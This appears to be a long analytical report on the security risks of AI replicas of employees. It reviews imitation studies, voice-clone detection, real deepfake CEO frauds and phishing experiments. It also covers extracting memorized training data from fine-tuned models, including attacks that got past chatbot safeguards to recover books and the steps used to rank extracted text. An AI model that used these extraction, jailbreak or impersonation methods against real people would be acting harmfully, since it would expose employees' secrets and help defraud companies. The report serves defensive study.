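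These averages somewhat overstate how well the models did. For the novels and the Telegram chats, AI models wrote the wrong answers, so a model could score well partly by spotting the one line that a human wrote. Only the microblog test used other people's real replies for all the wrong answers, and the best score on that test was 54%.

Writing a reply is harder for models than recognizing one. When models wrote their own, GPT-5 picked the most fitting reply from the model's attempt and the same three wrong answers. It picked the best model's reply 48.5% of the time. Across all the tests, models did best at word choice and keeping opinions consistent, and worst at tone and recalling personal details.

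Du and colleagues conclude that models remain considerably below humans, but their human baseline comes from only three annotators answering 50 microblog questions. The annotators, who didn't know the people, averaged 64%, against 60% for GPT-5, a difference of two questions. A bigger limitation for judging replicas is that each model saw only 15 to 30 turns of history, whereas a replica like Josh Bersin's draws on 15 years of email.

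Software can sometimes tell a copied style from the original when readers can't. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, gave a program a 500-word passage and two continuations, one by the human author and one by a model. By comparing style, the program picked the author's own continuation in about 81% of cases. It was right every time on transcripts of speech but only 55% of the time on academic prose, where guessing would score 50%. Formal business writing is probably closer to academic prose than to speech, which would make formal emails the easiest kind to fake. The models had only one passage to imitate and were not fine-tuned.

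### Does it think like the person?

A replica can sound like an employee but make decisions that employee would not. How well it copies the employee's judgment matters because vendors sell replicas that answer for absent staff, and because TrendAI considers a copied "mindset" the most dangerous thing an attacker could obtain.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, 2024) provides optimistic evidence on how closely a replica can match a person. Park's team had an AI interviewer talk to more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then gave the transcripts to a language model and asked it to answer surveys as each person would. The simulations scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. A later version of the paper adds results with Claude Opus 5.5.

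That is a ratio, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains. People don't answer the same way twice, so the researchers asked them again two weeks later and divided the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalized accuracy = (simulation's match with the person) / (person's match with their own earlier answers)

If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a score of 85% means the simulation got 68% of the answers right. Simulations given only a person's demographics scored about 70% on the same scale, so the two-hour interview added around 15 points.

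Later work on individuals is less encouraging. Twin-2K-500 is a public set of more than 2,000 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to over 500 questions. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that these twins reached 87.7% of the human ceiling on their original test, although their answers varied much less than real people's. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Olivier Toubia, who helped create the twins, co-wrote the paper, and builders rarely publish unfavorable results about their own product.

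Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the length of the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. This measure is generous, because random answers score 0.629. The twins scored 0.748, a model given just 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and one told nothing about the person scored 0.734.

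The correlation is more revealing because it measures whether people who answered higher than others had twins that also answered higher. It averaged 0.20, which means the twins captured about 4% of the variation between people. That beat demographics alone (0.145), so the 500 answers helped a little. But the twins mostly gave the answer that someone of that age, income and politics might give, and Peng and colleagues list stereotyping and excessive rationality among the twins' faults.

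Peng and colleagues' results differ from Park's partly because they calculated correlations differently. Park correlated one person's answers across many questions, which gives a model credit for knowing preferences that almost everybody shares. Peng and colleagues correlated answers to one question across many people. The second calculation is closer to what matters to a company, since an attacker wants to know what its particular finance chief would do, and could ask any chatbot what finance chiefs generally do.

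None of this research used work email, and survey answers about luxury goods are a poor guide to how someone approves invoices. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) found that twins built from records firms already hold on their customers, from loyalty programs and repeat surveys, are about as accurate as twins built from purpose-made interviews. So ordinary records may be enough to reach the current level of accuracy, which is low.

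A replica that can search a person's files can partly make up for not modeling how they think. If the finance chief wrote last March that anything under $50,000 could go through without a meeting, the replica can find the email. That is a serious leak of knowledge. On a new question with no precedent in the files, the replica will probably give a sensible but generic answer under the person's name. Colleagues may accept it anyway, because they don't know what the person would have said either.

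### Voice and face

Copying a voice takes less material than any other kind of copying. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' commercial service, using two short recordings of each person. They ran two separate tests, which people often confuse.

In the identity test, 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. They didn't know that some voices were synthetic. The typical listener said "same" for 100% of pairs of real clips from one speaker, 83% of pairs with one real clip and one clone, and 11% of pairs from two different speakers with similar voices. In the other test, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

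Voice clones scored lower on a harder identity test. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected 124,876 judgments on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners thought a clone and a real recording came from the same person 59% of the time. The fair comparison is 69%, the rate at which they matched two real recordings of one speaker from different interviews. They wrongly matched real recordings of different speakers 26% of the time. Clones therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap between a similar-sounding stranger and the real person. The same calculation on the figures from Barrington and colleagues gives about four-fifths, so these rather different experiments agree quite well when each is measured against its own baseline.

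*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) is the biggest study of how well people spot fake voices, with 1,768 players of an online listening game and 138 speech systems. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices. Players caught 71% of fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 61% of those from commercial services, which criminals can rent. They also rejected 36% of real recordings, up from 27%, so people have become more suspicious but no better at spotting fakes. A detection program in the same game was right 94.5% of the time, though such programs often do worse on unfamiliar speech systems.

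In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played scam-call clips to 22 listeners, who correctly told human from AI voices just 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The AI clips used stock voices rather than clones of specific people, so the test didn't measure how well a replica can impersonate a particular colleague. The human clips came from two people reading scripts with the "ums" already written in, which may explain why listeners mistook most of them for AI.

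Listeners on a real call aren't trying to spot a fake, and people who aren't paying attention detect fakes at close to chance, according to earlier research summarized in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026). It is less clear whether knowing the speaker helps. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested listeners on unfamiliar voices and notes that friends or partners might be harder to fool. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and correctly recognized the clone in only 37% of cases. The professor experiment is probably the better guide for a large company, because most staff know their chief executive's voice about as well as students know a professor's, from a distance and through a microphone.

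People also struggle with faces. In earlier work that Barrington and colleagues review, they could not tell AI-generated portraits from photographs, and their accuracy on video ranged from barely above chance to over 80% for fabricated political speeches. A meta-analysis of 56 studies, cited by Müller and Choong, found an overall deepfake detection accuracy of 55.5%. Most of this research tests whether people can tell if a face is real. These studies don't settle whether a colleague would accept a moving, talking copy of a particular person through a whole meeting.

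### How long could it last?

The experiments are all short. Clips in the voice studies mostly run for 5 to 15 seconds, and the text chats lasted three or ten minutes. That is long enough for a request to pay an invoice or reset a password. No experiment has measured a correspondence over several weeks, but a replica would probably do worse. The friends in *Who are you?* caught the copy largely through repetition, which takes time to show, and each new exchange is another chance for someone to mention New Orleans. A criminal who corrects the replica's drafts could keep up the impersonation much longer than a replica running alone.

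A stolen copy also becomes outdated, though its style should stay accurate longer than its knowledge. Guo and colleagues found that their best copy matched the volunteer's wording more closely as they added older messages, but the gains stopped at about eight years' worth. That suggests a person's style changes slowly. But their copy always had the latest messages too, so the test didn't measure how well a copy would do two years after the theft.

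## What have impersonation frauds and phishing experiments shown?

Criminals have used AI to pose as a victim's boss and steal tens of millions of dollars at a time, but nobody has reported a replica in any of these frauds. The criminals used a fake voice or face, some facts about the company and a story about a secret deal. The cases show what an impersonator can do with only these, and how victims and banks detected the fraud.

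### Arup, January 2024

Arup is a London-based design and engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees. In mid-January 2024, someone in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction the company had to carry out, according to the police account in the South China Morning Post. The message seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first, but put his doubts aside after a video call with people who appeared to be the CFO and several other colleagues.

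Gangcuangco's *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million* quotes police officer Baron Chan as saying that everyone else on that call was fake. Police said the criminals had made the video in advance from existing footage of the executives. The fake participants asked the employee to introduce himself, gave him orders and barely interacted with him before the meeting ended. The criminals then kept in touch with him by chat message, email and one-to-one calls.

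Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he raised the transactions with the group's headquarters, according to Dezeen. All the money had gone by the time police received a report on January 29, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Police announced the case in early February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

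Arup said the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems. If so, they worked from outside with fairly modest knowledge: who the CFO was, what he and his colleagues looked and sounded like, and who in Hong Kong could send money. A large firm's website and conference videos reveal much of that. The employee paid even though he seems to have had no real conversation with the fake CFO during the group call.

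### Ferrari and Singapore

An attempt to defraud Ferrari in July 2024 failed. Bloomberg reported that an executive received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They came from an unfamiliar number with Vigna's photograph as the profile picture. The sender mentioned a big acquisition and told the executive to expect a nondisclosure agreement. The executive then received a phone call in a voice that reproduced Vigna's southern Italian accent.

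The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the caller's intonation and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing. The criminals had copied things anyone can find in public, such as Vigna's accent and face, but they didn't know the title, which only he and the executive knew.

In Singapore in March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company got a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be its chief financial officer, and then joined a video call with deepfakes of senior executives. The criminals had chosen someone with the power to pay, and the director sent them about US$499,000. The director became suspicious only when they asked for another US$1.4 million, and went to the authorities early enough for police in Singapore and Hong Kong to recover the money.

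### Fideuram, February 2026

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) uses a Milan court's seizure decree to reconstruct a fraud against Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. On February 23, 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The impostor asked for help with the urgent purchase of a foreign bank and said the payments had to go through Fideuram to prevent a leak. Molesini noticed that the number was not the one he had for Messina, but the sender's familiar tone and references convinced him.

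The criminals then telephoned Molesini using a cloned voice of the managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. Molesini knew the man and recognized his voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which follows reporting by Corriere della Sera. The real lawyer knew nothing about it. The impersonator also supplied a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney apparently signed by Intesa's leadership, and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead.

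The criminals also sent Fideuram's head of finance a WhatsApp message, posing as Fideuram's chief executive, to say that Molesini would be in touch about urgent and confidential transfers. Software that detects cloned voices would have found nothing wrong with the conversation that followed, because the real Molesini, the chairman, was passing on a fraudulent order in good faith.

The first €4.98 million went to Portugal the same day. Six more transfers followed on February 24. On February 25, four payments totaling €42.565 million went to a company's account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong, bringing the three-day total to €95.18 million.

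Williams writes that Banco BPI, the Portuguese bank that received the first transfer, warned Fideuram on the third day that the payments looked suspicious, while il Giornale credits Fideuram's internal checks with raising the alarm. Both accounts credit people who examined the payments, not anyone who had dealt with the impostors. Fideuram got the Hong Kong money back, and another €13.1 million stayed frozen in Portugal. By the decree's figures, about €39.5 million is missing. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) puts the missing sum at some €36 million, which the criminals converted into cryptocurrency.

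Of the published cases, the Fideuram case shows the most inside knowledge. The criminals knew the chain of command in two companies, a lawyer the chairman would recognize, who controlled the payments, and how to sound like Messina in a private chat. Nobody has explained publicly how they learned this. They may have done careful research or read somebody's messages. A stolen mailbox or a few questions to a replica of the right person would have supplied most of it.

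### The New York indictment

The case against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit gives the best view of how criminals organize this kind of fraud. Prosecutors accuse them of stealing about $129 million with AI impersonations, but the three men have not been tried, and all the details are allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) says that police in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested them between June and September 2026, and that extradition requests are pending. The title's "super intelligence" is an odd choice of words, since the indictment says "artificial intelligence", as Brinsa points out in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, a commentary on the document.

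The group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, the Associated Press reports. It usually picked someone in accounts who could approve a large payment. On October 8, 2024, one such person at a major New York investment bank got an email supposedly from the chief executive. It came through an electronic signature service with a nondisclosure agreement attached, and named an outside lawyer to call. In these frauds, a phone or video call usually followed, with AI imitating the chief executive's voice and sometimes face.

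The fake chief executive then passed the employee on to the lawyer, played by another member of the group. The group used the names of real lawyers at very large firms, so an employee who looked one up would find a real person. Soall, who usually played the lawyer, kept a handwritten script for these calls. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, writes that the script was meant to stop victims from discussing the matter with fellow employees. According to Brinsa, the fake lawyer was to explain the secrecy by saying that the takeover target was a listed company. If an employee asked whether anyone else had signed the agreement, he was to reply that the boss had expected the question and that the "answer is not yet".

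The employee at the New York bank was deceived and authorized a wire, but the back office stopped it. The group was trying to steal about $2.85 million. The indictment doesn't explain why the back office stopped the wire, though that may be the most useful fact in the case. A month later, a Rhode Island bank lost about $2.6 million to the same scheme. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI to help steal*, lists five other losses: nearly $5 million at a hospital in Missouri, $2.9 million at one in California, $11.5 million at a British technology company, $4.6 million at a Massachusetts finance company and $5.2 million at a Florida pet food maker.

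These six losses average about $5.3 million. At that average, about 24 victims would account for the whole $129 million. There were thousands of targets, so perhaps one in a hundred paid, or fewer. This estimate is rough, because prosecutors may have chosen the largest losses as examples, and the real number of victims could be several times higher. Even then, the great majority of attempts failed.

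### How much of this fraud involves AI?

Impersonation frauds have shown far less than the headlines suggest, at least in the official figures. Victims reported losing $3 billion to business email compromise in 2025, according to the annual summary from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Only investment fraud had higher reported losses, at $8.6 billion.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) also counts losses in complaints that mention AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the total as $893 million, including $632 million from investment fraud and $30.3 million from business email compromise. The latter is about 1% of the money lost to business email compromise.

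The true share is almost certainly higher, because analysts apply the AI label only if the person filing the complaint mentions AI, and a treasurer who never learns that the voice on the phone was a clone will report an ordinary fraud. The $30.3 million for the whole year is only slightly more than Arup lost in a week, and less than a quarter of the sum in the New York indictment, although that scheme ran for longer and had victims abroad. Even if the true share were ten times as large, criminals would still have taken nine-tenths of the money without AI.

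Most impersonation frauds don't need an AI replica. Two methods require no voice or face and little writing. In one, a criminal breaks into a supplier's mailbox, waits for a real invoice and sends the customer a copy with a different bank account number. The customer is expecting the invoice, and its style looks normal because the supplier wrote it. In the other, a fraudster registers a web address one letter away from the company's own and sends a short, urgent note in the chief executive's name.

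Frauds involving a secret takeover and a lawyer are also older than voice cloning. Il Giornale places Fideuram in a line of Italian corporate frauds that includes the theft of €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont in 2018. According to press accounts at the time, several people deceived managers at the Indian subsidiary in a series of conference calls, playing the group's chief executive, a Swiss lawyer and other senior figures discussing a confidential acquisition in China. That fraud succeeded with human actors. Il Giornale calls the cloned voice at Fideuram a leap in quality. It may be one, since Molesini knew the lawyer personally and an actor would have had trouble fooling him, but it improved only one part of an existing type of fraud.

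### What phishing experiments have measured

Court cases mostly cover frauds that worked or nearly worked, but in experiments researchers can also count the people who didn't fall for a message. Most of these experiments study spear phishing, phishing written for a particular person, and most measure whether the recipient clicks a link.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues built a tool that did the whole job. It searched the web for information about each target, wrote a profile of what the person might respond to, and then composed and sent an email. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups:

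| Who wrote the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (arbitrary phishing emails, the control) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with a human checking and adjusting | 56% |

The AI emails drew 4.5 times as many clicks as the control emails, and adding a human barely increased that. Each group had only about 25 people, so one person's click changes a group's result by four percentage points. The experiment shows that both kinds of tailored email beat the control emails. It is too small to show that AI equaled the experts, because it could easily have missed a gap of 15 points between them. The control emails also differed from the others in more than personalization, so better writing may explain part of the advantage.

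This test dates from late 2024, and the models have improved greatly since. The more lasting result is how little effort it took to research the target. A human fraudster might spend an hour reading about someone before writing to them, while the tool did this automatically. Heiding and colleagues reported that the information it found was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

A follow-up by Heiding and Lermen, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), found a much lower click rate. They got commercial chatbots to write phishing emails and sent them to 108 older volunteers, 11% of whom clicked. The control group a year earlier had a similar rate, 12%, though the match may be a coincidence because the populations differ. The new emails appealed to older people in general and used no research on individuals, so the result fits the idea that knowledge of the target matters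 more than whether a person or an AI writes the email.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) studied the same question using ratings instead of clicks. One group of participants rated real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Another group, with similar knowledge of phishing, rated emails that a language model had written using people's public social media posts. The AI emails averaged 4.17 for realism, against 3.77 for the real ones.

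Among 35 AI-written emails, those rated as more personalized tended to arouse less suspicion. The rank correlation was −0.49, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite rankings and 0 means no relation. The sender's credibility had a similar correlation with suspicion, at −0.44. These results only partly support the common intuition that personal details make people less wary, because participants supplied all of the ratings, and someone who has already decided that an email looks genuine will tend to rate it well on everything.

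People in these studies also differ from people at work. Anyone asked to rate how suspicious an email is, as in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, is already thinking about fraud. Clicking a link is also a smaller step than making a payment, and the accountant at Arup had to fill in 15 payment orders. A message that gets half its readers to open a link might get very few of them to send money. No phishing experiment has measured this, because it would be difficult to get permission.

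### Messages from a colleague's own account

In all of these experiments, the email came from someone the recipient had no working relationship with. An attacker who controls a replica would write from inside the company, under a name people know. The closest case researchers have studied is lateral phishing, in which an attacker takes over one employee's email account and uses it to phish others.

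Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, searched 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organizations. They estimated that 11% of attackers who sent phishing emails from hijacked employee accounts got into at least one more colleague's account. This is a share of attackers, not recipients, so it can't be compared directly with a click rate, but it comes from real attacks on people who didn't know they were being studied.

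Although these hijackers could draw on the employee's entire correspondence, most sent generic messages about a shared document or a problem with an account. A few answered colleagues who wrote back to ask whether the email was genuine. The messages were persuasive mainly because they came from a real employee's account. This casts some doubt on the view that a replica's main danger is its imitation of a person, because the hijackers barely imitated anyone.

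AI could help an attacker make better use of a hijacked account, since a language model can read the whole mailbox in minutes. *SoK* (2025), a review of AI-written phishing, cites the one large trial in a working organization. Over 11 months, Bethany and colleagues sent a university's workforce of about 9,000 AI-written phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the university. The university's filters missed some of them. The emails were written in the institution's name, so the trial doesn't show what happens when a message sounds like a particular colleague.

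### What would a replica add?

Nobody has published an experiment that attempts fraud with a replica of the victim's colleague. Any conclusion about such fraud is an inference from these cases and from imitation tests, in which judges mostly chatted with a copy for a few minutes and had no money at stake.

An AI replica would most obviously help criminals answer questions. The Arup criminals avoided conversation on the group call, the New York script included a prepared response to one question, and the caller at Ferrari hung up when asked a question that no script could cover. A replica with access to Vigna's messages might have found the book, but only if he had recommended it in writing. A criminal with a cloned voice could type questions to the replica during the call and read out its answers, and a pause of a few seconds on a phone line is easy to explain.

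A hijacked replica would also remove a warning sign that appeared in both the Ferrari and Fideuram cases, the unfamiliar number, because its requests would arrive through the company's own system from an agent the recipient may have consulted the day before. Molesini noticed the unfamiliar number but went ahead anyway. Other people presumably notice it and stop, and their cases never reach the newspapers. I expect the loss of this sign would matter more than the quality of the imitation, because the hijackers in Ho and colleagues' data achieved so much with generic messages.

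A long correspondence is less clearly useful to this kind of thief. Fideuram's money left within three days of the first message and Arup's within about a week, and in both cases the criminals pressed for speed because every extra day gave the victim another chance to mention the deal to someone. A long correspondence could help more in other crimes. A spy who wants a research engineer's plans, or a fraudster waiting for a supplier's next big invoice, could use a replica to keep up a dull exchange for months, if its repetitions didn't give it away.

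Replicas might also let a criminal target many people at once. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built already does this by email, but the New York group still needed a person to play the lawyer on each call. Software that held those conversations would remove that limit. However, a replica imitates one person and is convincing mainly to that person's colleagues, so a group targeting thousands of companies would need a stolen replica for each. Within one company, twenty simultaneous requests for secret payments would soon get employees talking to each other. Smaller requests, such as asking forty colleagues for one document each, would work better at that scale.

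### The case that it would add little

The counterargument is that simple pretexts already succeed, as the losses to business email compromise and the Maire Tecnimont calls show. Someone who has broken into a company to steal a replica can often also take over a mailbox and send a false invoice the same day.

The cases support this up to a point. Once a victim believed the story, a better imitation would not have helped the fraudsters. After that, a back office, a Portuguese bank and the police saved money, and a more convincing imitation would not have swayed them because none of them was listening to the fake executive.

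The argument is weaker for the people who never believed the story. If roughly one target in a hundred paid in the New York case, a replica that persuaded one more in each hundred would double the takings. But it is unknown why the other attempts failed, so it is unclear how many a replica could have made succeed. A spam filter may have caught the first email, or the recipient may have ignored it or asked the boss in person. A replica inside the company's own chat system would get past the filter and be harder to ignore, but it would not stop employees from checking with the boss in person.

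A company that already runs replicas could easily measure part of this. It could send all staff the same harmless but improper request, to half from a colleague's replica and to the other half from an ordinary email account in the colleague's name, and count how many in each group comply. No company or vendor has published such a test so far.

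## What can be extracted from a model trained on an employee's files?

A company fine-tunes a replica on an employee's emails so that it learns how that person writes and what they know, but the model can also memorize some of the passwords, salaries and clients' phone numbers in those emails word for word. Extraction means recovering such text by questioning the model. In published experiments, attackers have recovered anything from a few percent to three-quarters of a model's private training text. The difference depends mostly on how much access they had, and outsiders who can only chat with the model recover the least.

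Training data extraction is a risk specific to replicas whose weights were fine-tuned on an employee's files. A replica that looks up files instead can leak them in other, usually simpler ways. Nobody seems to have published an extraction attack on a replica of a specific employee, so the closest evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned on other private text, including a real company's email.

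The amount of research on extraction is a poor guide to how much it matters. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or cryptographic protection for chats. Fewer than 8% covered the harms Mireshghallah and Li consider more pressing, such as agents that leak the documents they handle.

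### Why models memorize rare and repeated strings

Training tries to lower a model's −log *p* score. Most words in an email soon score close to zero, because thousands of other sentences use the same grammar and set phrases. A random nine-digit account number follows no pattern, so a model that can predict only that a digit comes next gives each possible digit a probability of 1/10. The whole number then scores 9 × −log(1/10), or about 20.7 with natural logarithms, and that score falls only if the model stores the number. A high score also causes a larger change to the weights, which has little effect on other predictions if the words before the number, such as the name of an escrow account, rarely appear in other contexts.

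Each time a string is repeated in training, it changes the weights in the same direction again. Fine-tuning usually goes over the data several times, so the model sees even a string from a single email more than once. Larger models also memorize more. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how much of *The Great Gatsby* can be extracted from Meta's Llama 2. The share was 1.2% for the version with 7 billion weights and 20.9% for the one with 70 billion. The same models had memorized hardly any of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, presumably because the web holds fewer copies of it.

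An attacker extracts memorized text in three steps. First, they get the model to write a lot of text, either without a prompt or from an opening they already know. They then rank the results by likelihood, since a model tends to give memorized text an unusually high probability. Repetitive text also gets a high probability, so some attackers divide the likelihood by the text's compressed length, or compare it with the likelihood under a second model that never saw the data. Finally, they check the best candidates, for example by trying a password or calling a phone number.

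Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested this procedure on GPT-Neo, a small open model, using 1,000 passages that each appeared only once in its training data. The attacker knew the first 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) of each passage and tried to recover the next 50. When the attacker made 20 attempts per passage and ranked them by likelihood alone, the best setup recovered about half of the passages exactly. More elaborate rankings barely helped. The passages came from a public extraction contest, so the rate may not hold for training text in general.

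### When does a leak count as memorization?

Researchers call a string extractable if an attacker who doesn't have the training data can get the model to reproduce it. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) uses a separate term, "discoverable", for strings the model reproduces only when prompted with the exact text that came before them in training. The distinction matters less inside a company, where a colleague who was copied on the first half of an email thread has the exact text that came before the second half.

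A model can give correct personal details without having memorized them. If it knows that a firm's email addresses follow the pattern of first name, dot, last name, it can work out a new one. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) found that when multilingual models produced a correct email address or phone number, most of it could usually be worked out from the prompt. English prompts produced slightly more email addresses, mainly Gmail ones, perhaps because the word "mail" in the prompt suggested "gmail". A correct guess is as useful to an attacker as a memorized detail, but the model would have made it without being fine-tuned on the employee's files.

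To avoid this confusion, researchers plant random secrets that nobody could guess. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues developed the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They inserted made-up secrets in a fixed format into the training data, trained the model, and measured each secret's exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

The rank is the secret's position when the tester sorts every possible secret by the probability the model gives it. Nine random digits have a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9. If the model ranks the planted number first, log₂(1) is zero and the exposure is the full 29.9 bits. If it ranks the number 1,000th, the exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. That is still a serious leak, because the attacker has a thousand numbers to try instead of a billion. A model that learned nothing about the number would typically rank it near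 the middle, for an exposure of about 1 bit.

Carlini and colleagues measured exposure in Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Exposure can reveal a leak before the model writes the secret out, but calculating it requires the model's probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show. A secret can also rank first among the candidates and still never appear in an answer, because the model may give other text a higher probability.

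### From GPT-2 to whole books

Carlini's team next looked for training text that nobody had planted. In 2021 they generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out the passages most likely to come from its training data, which included personal information. Companies then trained chatbots to answer questions instead of continuing whatever text they were given. This seemed to help for a while, but Milad Nasr's team showed that it mostly hid the problem. One of their attacks made ChatGPT stop responding like an assistant and output training text, and another used fine-tuning to undo the chat training, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

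Book extraction gives the clearest measurements, because anyone can check the output against the book. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) describes attempts in August and September 2025 to extract *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from four commercial models. The researchers recovered 95.8% of it nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 to do this. Famous books are an extreme case, though, because they occur many times in the training data. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books tested recovered 10% or less.

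Fine-tuning can bring such memorized text back. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose in a given author's style. Before this training, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of an average test book in matching runs of at least five words, the longest of which was 26 words. After training on an author's novels, the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, with single runs of more than 460 words. Training only on Haruki Murakami's novels led them to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. Most of the matching runs were only five to nine words long, so the output would look less copied than the percentages suggest. Fine-tuning on invented stories instead of real novels had little effect, which suggests that the reproduced text came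 from the models' original training.

Making a replica also involves training a general model to write like one person. The extracted text could come from the employee's files or from anything else about the employee that the general model had already memorized, such as records from an old data breach. A company that starts from a commercial model therefore can't assume that the provider's safeguards will still work after fine-tuning.

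### Fine-tuning on Enron's email

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, much of its email became public. The collection holds more than 600,000 messages from 158 employees, according to *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023). It remains the closest public equivalent to the material used to build employee replicas.

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on this email and attacked the resulting models in three ways. For extraction, they had the model write about 4 million tokens from an empty prompt and counted the personal details that matched the training emails. For reconstruction, the attacker had a sentence with a person's name blanked out and tried to restore the name. For inference, the attacker also had a list of 100 names that included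 the right one. The last column shows the same attacks on a model trained with differential privacy, a defense that adds noise during training.

| Attack on GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on Enron email | No defense | Differential privacy (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of the personal details recovered | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Extraction: share of the model's output details that were real | 35.4% | 11.6% |
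| Reconstruction: blanked-out name restored | 12.7% | 0.6% |
| Inference: right name picked from 100 | 50.5% | 3.8% |

Lukas and colleagues did not count details that GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning. This exclusion matters because details from a model's earlier training can be mistaken for leaks. *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* (Sun, Zemour and Vaidyanathan, 2023) also used Enron email, and one of its examples of a leaked detail is the name of Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, which any model trained on news reports could produce.

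In these results, attackers do much better when they already know something about the emails. An attacker who knows nothing about them recovers a small share of the details, with about two wrong ones for every right one, while one who already has the surrounding sentence and a shortlist of possible answers is right half the time. The second kind of attacker is realistic inside a company. A colleague who has seen a redacted memo about a dismissal and knows who works in the department has both the sentence and the list.

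Details that appeared twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often, and some leaked after appearing only once. A replica learns from one person's mailbox, where the same clients and projects recur, so it may memorize its employee's regular contacts better than GPT-2 memorized Enron's. However, GPT-2 is a small and very old model, and the researchers could have it continue text freely, which most chat windows don't allow.

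All these tests count exact matches, but people mostly ask a replica questions. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that word-for-word memorization doesn't necessarily predict what a model will reveal in its answers. A finance chief's replica could paraphrase a plan for layoffs and still score zero on an extraction test.

### Secrets the employee supplies

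A replica learns to predict the employee's reply from the conversation before it. If a client writes "please confirm code 2893" and the employee repeats the number, the model can predict it by copying it from the client's message. If the client asks for the code and the employee supplies it, the model has to store the code to predict it.

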